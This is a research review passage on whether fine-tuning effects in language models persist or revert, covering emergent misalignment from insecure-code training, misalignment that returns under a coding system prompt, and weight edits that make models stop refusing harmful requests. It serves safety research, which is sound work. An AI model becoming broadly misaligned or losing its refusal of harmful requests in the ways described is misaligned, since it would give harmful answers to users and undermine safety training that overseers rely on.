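A model can return to its original score after its fine-tuning is reversed and still keep traces of that fine-tuning. Huang, Chen and Dong fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, reversed the fine-tuning until the model's score matched the baseline, then measured the probability it gave to the data from the initial fine-tuning. In one run on safe conversations, the geometric mean probability per token was 25% in the original model, 32% after 128 steps of safety training and a reversal, and 35% after 1,024 steps and a reversal. Models fine-tuned for longer before the reversal also relearned the behaviour faster when trained on its data again.

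The original model had not been through the reversal stage, which used conversations from the same source. Some of the increase from 25% could therefore come from that stage. Training another copy on the reversal data alone would show how much.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that further training can return a fine-tuned model's behaviour to normal in some contexts but not others. The study used GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. After further training on 10,000 benign examples, one such model gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. It still gave a substantial number of misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the test included a system prompt about coding, which resembled the insecure-code training data.

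### Behaviour that returns without the weights

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) measured both behaviour and weights. The researchers edited the weights of five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to change one behaviour, then fine-tuned all the weights on general data. Because they edited the weights directly, they knew the exact size and direction of the displacement, but the experiment doesn't show how displacements made by fine-tuning behave.

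One edit made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and another made their answers shorter. The second stage was either supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here used scores from a reward model. The figures are averages over the five models.

| Measure | Original | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
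|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of brief answers (tokens) | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

If $E$ is the edit and $U$ the later change in the weights, the share of the edit that training reversed is

$$-\frac{\langle U,E\rangle}{\lVert E\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of the edit that later training reversed is 100% if training exactly cancels the edit and 0% if the later weight change is perpendicular to it. Across 20 runs, this fraction averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%, even though much of the refusal behaviour had returned. Models that recovered more of their refusal behaviour did not reliably reverse more of the edit.

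A network can recover its earlier output without its weights returning to their earlier values. Suppose the output is the sum of 1,000 weights, and an edit adds 1 to one of them. Gradient descent then restores the output by lowering each weight by 0.001, which reverses only 0.1% of the edit. Glass and colleagues suggest that changes in other weights likewise compensated for the edits in the language models, though they did not trace the mechanism.

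The SFT data explain much of the pattern. About 0.1% of the examples were refusals, and refusal returned. The data had no comparable examples opposing brevity, and on average most of the brevity effect survived, though it disappeared completely in SOLAR-10.7B. Unedited models still refused 94% of harmful requests after the same SFT, so the training maintained refusal in unedited models and moved edited models towards it. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends elasticity to individual training examples, which also makes reversion depend on the data.

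Total distance from the original weights would not have shown any of this. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same point about unlearning, the attempt to remove specific knowledge from a model. Total distance measures how much the weights changed but not which ones changed, and the paper argues that which ones changed affects whether the knowledge returns.

### Narrow and general solutions

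Continued training can also move a model towards a solution it has never reached before. A model can fit data such as insecure code with a narrow solution, which changes only how it writes code, or a general one, which makes it misaligned on many subjects. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo and colleagues had found the general solution much easier to reach, based on measures of efficiency and stability.

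If the general solution is also more stable, a model kept in the narrow solution by a training penalty might move to the general one once the penalty is removed. This would take the model further from its original behaviour, so it would show a preference for the general solution rather than a return.

Zhang and colleagues looked for alternatives to the general solution by training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They searched for runs with a lower training loss and less broad misalignment than another run. The largest such difference in misalignment shrank as they added test questions, so it was probably mostly due to chance. The runs could have reached the same minimum or different minima with the same broad effect.

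Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that models can learn a narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. They compared models fine-tuned on insecure code with models fine-tuned on secure code, and only two of 12 open models became broadly misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven combinations of model and seed that produced broad misalignment, the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average by the last checkpoint without significant broad misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this checkpoint at step 8 of 40, and further training on the same data made it broadly misaligned.

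This suggests that the model does not stay in the narrow stage as training continues. But a difference that is not statistically significant can still be real, so broad misalignment may have been growing slowly from the start. Measuring continuously with more test questions would show whether the model moves from one solution to another or drifts gradually.

### Separating attraction from reward

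An experimenter could test for attraction to an old solution by giving two models opposite histories. One would start with behaviour A and learn B, and the other would start with B and learn A. Both would then train on the same data, chosen to favour neither behaviour. If the data cause any drift, both models should move in the same direction. If each model is attracted to its old solution, the first should move back towards A and the second towards B.

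The fine-tuning may still have changed little and be easy to overwrite. To test this, the experimenter could train some copies of the first model towards A and others towards a new behaviour C, using data that comparable models without this history learn equally easily. If the fine-tuning is just easy to overwrite, the model should learn C as easily as A. If it learns A more easily, that would show that its history matters, but the reason could be that it retained knowledge of A.

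Showing that the weights have also returned requires separate evidence. The later updates would have to reverse a large share of the weight change from the original fine-tuning, by the measure Glass and colleagues used. A low loss barrier between the resulting model and the original would show only that they are linearly connected, which could already have been true before the behaviour returned.
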